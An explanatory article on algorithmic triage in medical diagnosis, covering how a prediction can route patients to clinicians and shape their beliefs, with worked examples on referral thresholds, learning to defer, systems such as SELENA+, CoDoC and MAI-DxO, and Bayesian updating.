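# Algorithmic triage in diagnosis: when a prediction decides which patients a clinician sees and shapes what the clinician concludes

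## What the triage model is

Algorithmic triage in diagnosis is the use of a computer's prediction to sort cases before a clinician has judged them. A program analyses a photograph, a scan or a patient's records and estimates whether a disease is present. Its prediction can determine whether a clinician examines the case, which clinician does, and how soon. It can also change what the clinician believes before examining the case. Health services now use such programs on retinal photographs, mammograms, chest X-rays and emergency scans, often because they have too few people to read all the images.

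Eye screening for people with diabetes is a simple case. Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, has no symptoms in its early stages, when treatment works best. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024) describes the screening procedure for a trial in the Kilimanjaro region of northern Tanzania. Suppose a woman with diabetes attends a clinic there. She gets a drop in each eye and waits half an hour for her pupils to widen. A medical photographer takes two pictures of each retina and drags the files into a program called SELENA+. The laptop displays either "Referable" or "Non-referable" within seconds, according to *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme* (Cleland, Makupa and colleagues, 2024).

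If the result is "Referable", the photographer immediately explains the disease, tells her that it can blind her and that treatment is effective, and refers her to the eye department of the regional referral hospital. An ophthalmologist there examines her, makes the diagnosis and offers laser treatment or injections if she needs them. If the result is "Non-referable", she goes home until her next screening and no specialist examines her. In both cases the program's output has shaped the final decision, meaning the diagnosis or plan the patient receives.

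On the older route, a trainee ophthalmologist graded the photographs back at the hospital, and patients received their results by text or telephone, typically two to four weeks later. Tanzania has 0.8 ophthalmologists per million people, compared with a world average of 31.7. The new route raised the share of patients with referable disease who reached a specialist within eight weeks from 18.2% to 35.9%, according to *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), an announcement from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

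### Three models of collaboration

The name "triage model" comes from the philosophers Grote and Keeling (2022), whose *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes three ways in which a clinician and an algorithm can reach a diagnosis together. They use the scheme to argue that a biased algorithm can be acceptable if the final decisions are fair, but it is useful well beyond that argument.

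In the peer model, the clinician and the algorithm answer the same question, and someone then has to weigh the two answers. One way is to add the clinician's and the algorithm's probabilities for each candidate diagnosis, then rescale the totals so that they sum to one. If a doctor puts pneumonia at 60% and heart failure at 40%, and the algorithm puts them at 80% and 20%, the combined figures are 70% and 30%. Alternatively, the clinician treats the algorithm's answer as a second opinion, proceeding with more confidence where the two agree and working through the reasons on each side where they differ. Grote and Keeling point out that the well-known contests between algorithms and specialists presuppose this model. Grote (2021) observes in *Where Algorithms and People Are Allies* that those contests put the specialists at a disadvantage by making them diagnose from images alone, without the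 records and conversations they rely on in practice.

In the auditing model, the algorithm comes after the clinician. A junior doctor names a diagnosis, and the program flags it only if it is missing from the program's own list of plausible diagnoses. An auditing program can also look across many cases. It might find, for instance, that a cardiologist misreads heart traces more often in patients who use cocaine, so the cardiologist can see where to improve.

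In the triage model, the algorithm's prediction is "causally upstream" of the clinician's judgement, meaning that it comes earlier and can alter that judgement. Grote and Keeling also describe an algorithm's score as upstream of the *final decision*, but this is true in the peer model as well, where the algorithm's probabilities feed into the combined figure. Triage differs because the clinician sees the prediction before forming their own judgement. A hospital that shows doctors the prediction before they have looked at the scan is therefore using triage in practice, even if it calls the prediction a "second opinion".

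### Routing and informing

Grote and Keeling's example does not quite fit their definition. Under the definition, the clinician's judgement is "enhanced in virtue of the clinician's knowledge of the prediction". In the example, a retinal algorithm detects early disease so that the patient can go on to see a specialist. The prediction matters there because it gets the patient to the specialist, and the specialist's knowledge of it plays no part.

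A prediction can affect a diagnosis through routing and through informing, and these effects can occur separately. Routing is the prediction's effect on whether, when and by whom a case is examined. Informing is its effect on what the clinician believes about the case. Both lead to the final decision, but routing can do so without a clinician's involvement, as it does for the patient whose result is "Non-referable".

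The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a class of device that does little more than route scans. The FDA's *Product Classification* describes radiology triage software that picks out urgent scans for review but "does not provide information from the image analysis other than triage and notification". Under the regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, such a device does not mark or highlight any location in the image. The notification is still information, though, because a radiologist who finds a scan at the front of the queue knows that something put it there.

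The role of a prediction that only informs the clinician is easiest to see in an experiment where every case gets read. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), UK radiologists each reviewed 100 brain scans taken without contrast dye, half of them from patients whose tumours would show up with the dye. They judged whether a tumour would show up and rated their confidence, first from the scans alone and then, within the same week, with a model's prediction beside them. The prediction did not select the scans or rank them by urgency. The unaided reading always came first because a radiologist who had already seen the prediction might remember it.

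Many hospital systems use a prediction both to set the order in which clinicians see patients and to inform the diagnosis. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied a program that checks chest scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, across a large US health system. When the program detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays a bright orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious region. A scan without a detected clot keeps its place in the queue and gets a grey indicator. If patients in such a system fared better, a simple comparison of patients before and after the program arrived would not show whether the improvement came from the earlier reading, the heat map, or both.

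A later scheme does separate the two. In an editorial that RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* summarises, the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol propose an "AI-first" model, in which software prepares the clinical context and a radiologist then interprets the case, and a "case allocation" model, in which some cases go to software, some to a radiologist and some to both. The first is mostly informing and the second mostly routing. (Their remaining model has the radiologist begin and the software draft the report.)

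### What triage promises and what it costs

The triage model is attractive because it directs scarce expertise to where it is needed. According to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Thailand has 1,500 ophthalmologists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, or one for every 3,000 patients. Only 200 of these ophthalmologists are retinal specialists, half of whom practise in Bangkok, and most of the patients live far from any hospital that has a retinal specialist. Grote and Keeling argue that if a program can do the first sorting, patients who need an expert can see one before their condition deteriorates, and cheaply, because no clinician has to perform the initial assessment.

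One risk they identify is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An ophthalmologist who knows that the program flagged a patient may find it hard to assess that patient independently. Independent assessment matters because, as Grote notes, doctors and algorithms tend to make different mistakes, so each could catch some of the other's. The more a doctor relies on the prediction, the less likely the doctor is to catch its mistakes, and novices seem to rely on it most. Radiologists using the lung-clot system rejected 30% of its positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. According to Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, this drop could mean either that the radiologists had learned when the program was right or that they had developed automation bias, which means accepting an automated suggestion despite evidence against it.

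The algorithm can also produce a false negative, failing to flag a patient who has the disease and who therefore never reaches a specialist. Even an algorithm with excellent average performance produces some false negatives. In Tanzania, SELENA+ also misses patients who would not appear in any measure of its accuracy on retinopathy. It detects only diabetic retinopathy, so it does not refer a patient who has glaucoma, another cause of blindness. Cleland and colleagues say that a human grader would typically have spotted such a case and referred it.

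Showing a doctor the model's prediction can lead to confirmation bias, and using the prediction to route patients can keep some from ever reaching a specialist. A hospital that hides the prediction from the examining doctor reduces the bias but does nothing for the patients who never reach a specialist.

Grote and Keeling propose a "division of labour" standard for judging whether a model's drawbacks are acceptable. When a doctor checks an emergency patient for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that takes time from other work. Some of that work only a clinician can do, such as making sure that a patient understands a treatment well enough to consent to it. An arrangement therefore meets the standard if no other way of dividing the tasks would produce better health outcomes, which include patients' total welfare, their satisfaction and trust, and fairness between groups.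 Any of the three models can meet the standard in the right circumstances.

Taken literally, this standard is close to impossible to demonstrate, since it compares an arrangement with every conceivable alternative and a clinic can test only two or three. But it does rule out the common shortcut of justifying an arrangement by showing that an algorithm matches specialists on a set of images. The relevant comparison is between what happens to patients under each whole arrangement. In Kilimanjaro, the alternative was a trainee's grading that arrived weeks late. Under the new arrangement, the photographer also counselled patients, which photographers there had not done before, and how well the photographer does this affects the outcome just as the software does. Evidence of this kind is still thin. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) finds that most studies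 evaluate algorithms in isolation.

### Measuring the algorithm

The accuracy of the algorithm by itself is still where any assessment has to begin, because it determines how many people land on the wrong side of the sorting. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested a retinal program called IDx-DR in ten US primary care sites and compared its output with that of an expert reading centre. They had complete results for 819 people. Scaled up to 1,000 patients, their counts come to this:

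| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags the patient | 211 | 79 | 290 |
| Program does not flag the patient | 31 | 679 | 710 |
| Total | 242 | 758 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased people whom the program correctly flags, here 211 of 242, or 87%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears, here 679 of 758, or 90%. Abràmoff and colleagues treat sensitivity as the safety criterion because the 31 missed patients get no referral, whereas the 79 healthy people flagged by mistake will see an eye specialist who can correct the error. Those 79 people still use up appointments, which is a real loss where specialists are scarce.

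Prevalence is the share of the group that has the disease, here 24%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 211 of 290, or 73%. An ophthalmologist who knows these figures can infer from the referral alone, before any examination, that a new patient's probability of disease is 73% rather than 24%. This is why it is so hard to route patients to a clinician without also informing the clinician about their likely diagnosis.

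Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If the same program, with the same sensitivity and specificity, screened 1,000 people of whom only 5% had the disease, it would flag 44 of the 50 people with the disease and 99 of the 950 without it. The positive predictive value would drop to 31%, so more than two-thirds of the people referred to a specialist would not have the disease. The investigators had raised the trial's prevalence by enriching the sample with people more likely to have the disease. Among the 500 people they enrolled without enrichment, prevalence was 19%.

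The table also leaves out 33 people whose photographs the program rejected as too poor to analyse, ten of whom had the disease. A triage arrangement needs a plan for such patients. When Google tried its own retinal program in Thai clinics, the study at first referred all of them to an ophthalmologist. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) reports that her team changed this after watching nurses work in 11 clinics. Eye specialists began reviewing the poor images alongside the patient's records before any referral, which spared some patients an unnecessary journey and a day's missed work.

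When a program produces a score, all of these figures except prevalence depend on the threshold, the score at or above which the program flags a case. Lowering the threshold flags more people, both diseased and healthy, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lower threshold caught 12 of the 31 missed patients in the table and flagged another 80 healthy people. Sensitivity would rise from 87% to 92%, specificity would fall from 90% to 79%, and the eye clinic would have 382 people to see instead of 290. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how much a missed case harms the patient and how many appointments the clinic has.

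## Deciding which cases go to a clinician

A referral rule determines, from a prediction, whether a case goes to a clinician. The simplest rule is a threshold on a program's score. There are two defensible ways to set the threshold. It can be based on how likely the patient is to have the disease, or on how much more likely the algorithm is than the clinician to get the case wrong. The two methods can lead to opposite decisions about the same patient.

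### Referral by risk

Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the disease, given the algorithm's prediction. Let *B* be the benefit of finding the disease in someone who has it, and *c* the cost of the examination, in the same unit. An examination brings the benefit *B* with probability *p* and costs *c* either way, so a clinic should refer the patient when

*p* × *B* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* ÷ *B*.

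The threshold is the ratio *c* ÷ *B*. A clinic can set it by deciding how many examinations one discovered case is worth, without putting a monetary value on eyesight. If it decides on 50, then *c* is one-fiftieth of *B* and the clinic should refer everyone whose probability of disease exceeds 2%. The value of *c* includes the clinician's time, the patient's journey and the harm that false alarms do to healthy people.

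The formula assumes that the clinician finds the disease in every patient who has it. If the clinician finds it in only 85% of those patients, the expected benefit falls to 0.85 × *p* × *B*, and the threshold rises from 2% to about 2.4%.

The rule also requires *p* to be a true probability, so about two in every hundred patients given a score of 2% should have the disease. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021), in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, warn that deep neural networks, the type of program behind most image analysis, are poorly calibrated, meaning their scores do not match the actual frequency of disease. A clinic therefore has to check how often disease occurs at each score among its own patients, and keep checking after deployment, because the match can change.

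### Referral by comparative error

The risk rule assumes that the patient benefits only if a clinician finds the disease. If the algorithm's answer can instead stand as the final decision, the reason to involve a clinician is that the clinician would be right more often than the algorithm.

Count each wrong diagnosis as a cost of 1, and measure the clinician's time on the same scale as *c*. If the algorithm decides case *x*, the expected cost is the probability that the algorithm is wrong about *x*. If the clinician decides, the expected cost is the probability that the clinician is wrong about *x*, plus *c*. Referral is the cheaper option when

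algorithm's expected error on *x* − clinician's expected error on *x* > *c*.

Where a missed disease is worse than a false alarm, the same inequality holds with each error weighted by the harm it does.

Here are three retinal photographs, with invented numbers. An examination costs 0.02, and finding a case is worth 1.

| Photograph | Probability of disease | Algorithm's expected error | Clinician's expected error | Risk rule | Comparative-error rule |
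|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmistakable advanced retinopathy | 99% | 1% | 1% | Refer | Do not refer |
| A few ambiguous spots | 30% | 30% | 10% | Refer | Refer |
| Clear, healthy-looking retina | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | Do not refer | Do not refer |

The risk rule sends the patient with advanced retinopathy to the ophthalmologist because she is almost certainly ill. The comparative-error rule does not, because an ophthalmologist looking at her photograph would only confirm the algorithm's result.

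The right rule depends on the clinician's job. In Kilimanjaro, the ophthalmologist who examines a referred patient also offers the laser treatment, so leaving this woman out would make no sense. If the clinician only reads the photograph, and a positive result from the program leads straight to a treatment appointment, the clinician's reading is wasted effort. Much of the confusion about "deferring to the clinician" comes from applying a rule designed for clinicians who only read photographs to clinicians who also treat patients.

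They can also disagree about patients who are probably healthy. A patient might have a 5% probability of disease that is still too early to show up in a photograph. If the algorithm calls such patients' photographs normal, it will be wrong 5% of the time, and so would an ophthalmologist looking at the same photographs. The risk rule refers these patients because 5% is above its 2% threshold, but the referral helps only if the ophthalmologist has more information than the photograph provides, such as from a direct examination of the eye.

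If the program's probabilities are accurate and it always gives the answer with the lower expected harm, the comparative-error rule never refers anyone whom the risk rule would send home. Calling a patient healthy is wrong with probability *p*, so a clinician can prevent at most an average of *p* errors per patient. If the probabilities are inaccurate, the comparative-error rule may refer patients whom the risk rule would send home. For example, a program that often misses disease in blurred photographs might give one of them a score of 1%. The risk rule would send that patient home based on the score, but a comparative-error rule that used a separate estimate of the program's error on blurred images would refer the patient to a clinician.

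### Chow's reject rule

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out an early form of the comparative-error rule in the 1950s and 1970s, for machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could name a character or reject it, leaving it for a person to handle. Chow gave an error a penalty of 1 and a rejection a fixed penalty *d*. The chance that the machine's most probable answer is wrong is one minus that answer's probability. The machine should reject the character when that chance exceeds *d*.

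For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this means referring every case whose probability of disease lies between *d* and 1 − *d*. With *d* at 0.1, the clinician gets the cases between 10% and 90%, and the algorithm diagnoses disease above that range and rules it out below. If *d* is 0.5 or more, the algorithm never refers anyone, because the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

Chow's rule is the comparative-error rule for a clinician who is equally good at every case. The fixed cost *d* is then the clinician's constant error rate plus the cost of the clinician's time. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) observe in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that much of the later research kept this simplification, with a constant cost for each deferral and no predictions by human experts. This fits clinics poorly, because spots that are hard for a program to classify are often hard for an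 ophthalmologist too. A clinic that follows Chow's rule can therefore fill its appointments with patients for whom the ophthalmologist does little better than the program.

### Why full automation can lose to a weaker partner

Dividing cases between doctors and an algorithm can produce fewer errors than giving the algorithm every case, even when the algorithm is more accurate than doctors on average. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, tested this on retinal photographs that many doctors had graded individually. They treated as correct the grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussing each photograph. The individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%. Dividing the photographs between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%.

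Part of the gain came from differences between photographs. The algorithm did better on more of them than the doctors did, but the doctors were less likely to be wrong on 5% of the photographs, which the average does not show.

The rest came from the doctors' time. Suppose a service has 1,000 photographs and enough doctors to provide 1,000 grades. Without an algorithm, each photograph gets one grade. If the algorithm takes half of the photographs, each of the remaining 500 can get two. Raghu and colleagues write the whole problem as a minimisation. The service divides the cases into a set *S* for the algorithm and a set *T* for the doctors, assigns *k* units of human effort to each case in *T*, and tries to make

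(sum of the algorithm's errors over *S*) + (sum of the doctors' errors over *T*, given the effort on each case)

as small as possible without exceeding the total effort available. Full automation is the special case in which *S* contains everything. A service with no algorithm is the case in which *T* does.

Raghu and colleagues solved the problem approximately by giving each photograph a triage score equal to the doctors' expected error minus the algorithm's. The photographs with the highest scores went to the algorithm. Neither error is known in advance, so they trained two more networks to predict them. A cruder score, which uses only how close the algorithm's output is to 50%, also beat both full automation and doctors working alone, though by less. Sorting by the actual errors brought much larger gains than sorting by the predicted ones, but no clinic could do that. Raghu and colleagues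 infer that learning to predict who will be wrong might now improve results more than making the diagnosis itself slightly more accurate.

They also asked what happens if a health service regards an algorithm's error as worse than a doctor's. One might expect a strong enough preference for human judgement to rule out automation. But on 44% of the photographs, chosen by the triage score, the algorithm made no errors at all, and zero errors cost nothing however heavily one weights them. I would not lean on that zero too hard

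A statistician might reply that the 44% marks the point at which errors began to appear in those same photographs, so a new batch would probably contain a few errors before that point. The network also dates from 2019, and its error rates are out of date. But the argument for dividing the work between algorithm and clinician requires only that an algorithm's errors cluster in some kinds of case and that someone can predict which kinds.

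### How limited capacity sets the threshold

Okati and colleagues proved what the best division looks like when a clinic can examine only a fixed share of its cases. Call that share *b*. For any given algorithm, the best rule is to refer case *x* when

algorithm's expected loss on *x* − clinician's expected loss on *x* > *t*,

where loss is the cost of a wrong answer and *t* is a single threshold that depends on *b*. No more elaborate rule does better.

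The left-hand side is the gain from referring the case. A clinic gets the largest total gain from its appointments if it ranks the cases by gain and refers from the top until the appointments run out or the next referral would bring no gain. The threshold *t* is the gain at the stopping point.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 photographs arrive each week. Referral would prevent 0.30 errors per case in 40 cases, 0.10 in another 80 and 0.02 in another 200. In the other 680, the clinician is no better than the algorithm. A clinic with 100 appointments should take all 40 cases from the top group and 60 from the next, so its threshold is 0.10. With 200 appointments, it should take both groups and 80 cases from the third, which lowers the threshold to 0.02. With 400, it should take 320 cases and leave 80 appointments empty, because further referrals would not prevent any errors.

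In the comparative-error rule, the clinic had to choose a value for the cost of the clinician's time, *c*. Here the shortage of appointments determines that value. At 100 appointments a week, one more would prevent 0.10 errors, so an appointment is worth 0.10 errors whatever the clinician's hourly pay. A threshold set at one hospital therefore may not suit another that uses the same software. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (2026) tests a program that refers uncertain images to a clinician. It cautions that the program's thresholds are not ready for clinical use, and that a clinic would have to set them according to how many dermatologists it has, how urgent the cases are, and how much worse it is to miss a melanoma than to raise a false alarm.

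Okati and colleagues also conclude that, under fairly general conditions, the best algorithm for full automation is not the best one for triage. Developers usually train an algorithm to do well on all cases. If clinicians will take the hardest tenth, training the algorithm to do well on that tenth has no benefit and may make it less accurate on the cases it will decide.

The theorem uses each case's expected losses, which nobody knows for a new patient. Okati and colleagues therefore train a second model to approximate the ideal rule, and this approximation can be wrong. Their experiments with real data were in content moderation and scientific discovery, so the medical evidence has to come from other studies.

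### Learning to defer

Learning to defer means training a program to decide, case by case, whether to answer or hand the case to a human. The methods differ mostly in how much information about the human they use.

Liu and colleagues' method uses no information about the clinician who receives the deferred cases. They trained 50 neural networks on the same diagnostic task from different random starting points. Another network took the 50 predictions, along with measures of how far they disagreed, and returned either a diagnosis or "defer". A weight in the training procedure controlled how readily it deferred. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs that shows on chest X-rays, the method deferred 36% of patients and reached an F1 score of 0.96 on the rest (F1 is high only when sensitivity and positive predictive value are both high). An earlier method without the measures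 of disagreement had to defer 69% to reach the same score.

Another of their tests showed that uncertainty can be a misleading guide to which predictions are wrong. The networks predicted from insurance records whether a patient had any of a set of serious long-term conditions. All 50 networks agreed for 86% of patients, but many of those unanimous predictions were wrong. A rule that deferred patients only when the networks disagreed could therefore defer at most 14% of them, and it raised the F1 score only from 0.70 to 0.73. The trained deferral network reached 0.82, but it deferred about half of the patients.

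These scores cover the patients the program kept. Liu and colleagues also report an overall score for all patients, but they calculate it by assuming that every deferred patient gets the correct diagnosis. That assumption is least safe for the hardest cases, which may be the ones the program defers.

CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, instead uses how clinicians actually performed on past cases. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which is designed to work with a diagnostic program that a hospital has bought and cannot alter. For each past case, CoDoC needs the program's score, the clinician's opinion, and the correct diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test, and it never analyses the image itself.

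CoDoC uses these records to estimate how clinicians perform at each score. If a mammogram scores just below the program's cut-off, the program would call it normal. Radiologists reading mammograms with that score would catch some cancers that the program would miss, but they would also recall some healthy women for further tests. Above the cut-off, where the program would recall everyone, radiologists would clear some healthy women but also dismiss some cancers. CoDoC weighs these gains and losses using the balance between sensitivity and specificity that the service has chosen, and defers to clinicians at the scores where the gains outweigh the losses.

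Cancers are rare in screening, and the part of the UK data that Dvijotham and colleagues used to fit the deferral rule contained only 243 of them among 12,169 cases. With so few cancers, many pairs of cut-offs fit the data equally well, but not all of them will work on future cases. CoDoC therefore smooths the estimates, so that the estimate for each score also uses data from cases with neighbouring scores.

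Researchers tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women screened in England, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. They compared it with the usual double reading, in which two radiologists read each examination and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC either gave the result itself or sent the case through the full double-reading process. At one setting, sensitivity rose from 67.6% to 71.0% while specificity fell from 96.1% to 95.1%. At another, sensitivity stayed about the same and specificity rose to 96.9%, which would mean 31 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women instead of 39, with about two-thirds less work for radiologists.

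On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial programs. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues show that no deferral rule based on the program's score could have helped significantly. Before buying anything, a hospital can check its own records for a range of scores in which its clinicians outperform the program. If there is no such range, a deferral rule based on the score won't help.

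The clinicians' opinions in these tests came from ordinary practice, where they read every case. Under CoDoC they would see only the deferred cases and would know why those cases had reached them. This might raise or lower their sensitivity, and past records cannot show which.

A more recent method uses more than a single score's history to estimate reliability. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) describes a program that stages liver fibrosis (scarring) from CT scans and a decision model that flags results as unreliable. In the main test, the decision model referred 36 of 192 patients to the radiologist. For 23 of the 36, the radiologist's stage matched the reference standard or was closer to it than the program's. The proportions were similar in two external test sets, at 19 of 26 and 3 of 4. Roughly a third of the referrals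 therefore brought no improvement, and the combined system's overall accuracy was only equal to or slightly higher than that of the radiologists' reports or the program alone.

### What a referral rule costs in missed disease

Most services have a program, a threshold and a rough idea of how good their clinicians are, but no estimate of each clinician's error on each case. The first three are enough to work out how triage changes the number of cases found.

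Suppose a service screens 10,000 people for a cancer that 100 of them have. At the chosen threshold, the algorithm has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. It flags 95 of the 100 people with cancer and 3,960 of the 9,900 without it, so the service refers 4,055 people. Prevalence among them is 95 ÷ 4,055, or 2.3%, up from 1% in the whole group. The service does not refer the other 5,945 people, five of whom have cancer.

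The clinician's sensitivity is 85%. Without triage, the clinician would examine all 10,000 people and find 85 cancers. With triage, the clinician can find only the 95 cancers that the algorithm has flagged. If the two make their errors independently, the clinician finds 85% of these, or 80.75. Triage therefore avoids 5,945 examinations, but the clinician finds 4.25 fewer cancers.

Independence is a convenient assumption and seldom true, but the answer cannot stray far from it:

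| The five cancers that the algorithm misses | Clinician's sensitivity on referred cases | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician would have found all five | 80 of 95, or 84.2% | 80 |
| The clinician's errors are independent of the algorithm's | 85% | 80.75 |
| The clinician would have missed all five too | 85 of 95, or 89.5% | 85 |

Triage does the least damage when the algorithm and the clinician miss the same cancers. The clinician never sees the cases that the algorithm clears, so any cancer among them that only the clinician would have caught goes undetected. In the peer model, by contrast, it helps if the two make different mistakes.

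Even the best of these outcomes only equals the 85 cancers found without triage. Sending fewer people to the same clinician cannot by itself uncover anything new. To break even, the clinician must find 85 of the 95 referred cancers:

required sensitivity on referred cases = clinician's sensitivity without triage ÷ algorithm's sensitivity = 0.85 ÷ 0.95 = 89.5%.

If the errors are independent, the clinician has to improve by four and a half percentage points. Using the saved examinations for second readings could achieve that. If two clinicians read each of the 4,055 cases, they would do 8,110 readings, still fewer than 10,000. If their errors were also independent and either could raise the alarm, together they would find 97.75% of the referred cancers, or about 93. Real readers tend to overlook the same faint tumours, so they would find fewer than that, and false alarms would rise. But the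 same reallocation of effort helped with the photographs in Raghu and colleagues' study, and a service that doesn't spend the saved time on the remaining cases loses that benefit.

The risk rule determines whether missing 4.25 cancers is acceptable. Examining the 5,945 unflagged people would find one more cancer for every 1,400 examinations, compared with one for every 50 in the referred group. A service that would not do 1,400 examinations to find one cancer should accept missing the 4.25.

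All of this assumes that the clinician could have examined everyone. If the service has capacity for only 4,055 examinations, choosing people at random would bring in about 41 of those with cancer, and the clinician would find about 34 of them. With triage, the clinician would find more than twice as many.

If the clinic can examine only 2,000 people, the algorithm needs a higher threshold for referral. Suppose this threshold lowers its sensitivity to 85% and raises its specificity to 81%. The service then refers 1,966 people and finds about 72 cancers. To match a service that examined everyone, the clinician would need a sensitivity of 0.85 ÷ 0.85, or 100%, among the people referred.

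### When the algorithm alone is more accurate

Clinicians have something to add in all of these examples, but it is now unclear whether they do for some kinds of diagnosis. On 22 October 2026, in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI announced a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system starts with a short description of a patient, decides what to ask and which tests to order, and revises its diagnosis as it gets results. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it reached the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians did so in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

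*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version in which a single language model played five doctors. One kept a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chose tests, one argued against the leading diagnosis, one objected to expensive tests that would reveal little, and one checked the others' work. A separate language model held the case file and released a finding only when the system or the physician asked for it.

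Under the comparative-error rule, these results give little reason to refer such a case to a generalist for an opinion. If the physicians had a 36% chance of being right on every complex case, referral would help only when the system's chance was below 36%, and the threshold would be lower still after accounting for the physician's time. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, also reports that the diagnostic work-up was cheaper when the system designed it.

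Some cases might still be worth referring. The system was wrong in 17% of the complex cases. If the physicians' successes were independent of its failures, they would have solved 36% of those, or about 6% of the total, and a perfect referral rule would raise accuracy from 83% to 89%. If the physicians also failed on all the cases the system got wrong, the gain would be zero. We can't tell from the averages which is closer to the truth. A rule that picked the wrong cases would lower accuracy, since each mistaken referral would replace an answer that is probably right with one that is probably wrong. The benefit of referral also depends on who receives the case. The study compared the system with individual physicians, but a hospital would send a baffling case to a specialist or a team.

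The risk rule still applies almost unchanged, because patients need clinicians for more than an opinion. In the simulation described by Nori and colleagues, a request for an examination finding returned a sentence of text, and if the finding was not in the case file, the language model generated a plausible one. In a hospital, someone has to press on the abdomen, take the biopsy and treat what it reveals. A very accurate algorithm shifts the clinician's role from deciding what is wrong to gathering the evidence and acting on the answer, so the referral rule should select patients who need a clinician for those tasks.

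The journal cases also differ from emergency patients because each had a diagnosis worth publishing, whereas many people in an emergency department have nothing serious. Triage has to identify those people without sending home the few who are seriously ill. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes some evidence from real patients. In a separate study published in *Science*, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model actual emergency cases and graded its diagnoses at three points, from triage to admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors.

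Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on patients in the emergency waiting room at the same Boston hospital. Patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments of the same patients. The results could show where the physicians were right and the system was wrong, the information required for a comparative-error rule. Microsoft has not given a start date.

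## Deciding what the clinician is told, and when

After a referral rule selects the cases, the service has to decide what to tell the clinician about the prediction. It can show the score, show only the case's priority, reveal the prediction after the clinician's first reading, or hide it. The choice depends on how much a prediction should change a clinician's beliefs and how much it changes them in practice, which are often different.

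### How a flag should change belief

Bayes' rule gives the right amount. It is easiest to apply to odds, the probability that a patient has the disease divided by the probability that the patient does not:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio of a flag is how many times more often the algorithm flags people with the disease than people without it. In the screening example, one person in 100 has cancer, and the algorithm has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. It flags 95% of people with cancer and 40% of people without it, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 99 by this ratio gives odds of about 2.4 to 99, a probability of 2.3%. The likelihood ratio for no flag is 0.05 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.083, which lowers the probability from 1% to 0.08%.

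A referral carries the same information as the flag that caused it, even if the clinician never sees a score. A clinician who doesn't know about the referral rule will start from 1% and underestimate the patient's risk of cancer. Suppose the examination reveals a sign that is 20 times as common in people with cancer as in people without it, and is unrelated to whatever triggered the flag. The clinician will conclude that the risk is 17%, but starting from the correct figure of 2.3% would give 32%.

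The starting probability also determines how strong a sign the clinician needs before acting. If the clinician recalls everyone whose probability of cancer exceeds 5%, the requirements are these:

| What the clinician knows | Starting probability | Likelihood ratio a sign needs to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the algorithm's result | 1% | 5.2 |
| The algorithm flagged the case | 2.3% | 2.2 |
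| The algorithm did not flag the case | 0.08% | 63 |

The last row matters in worklist prioritisation, where clinicians read every case and can see which ones have no flag. A reader who follows Bayes' rule will demand a sign 12 times as strong as usual before recalling an unflagged patient. This is correct on average, but it makes the reader more likely to miss the cancers that the algorithm missed.

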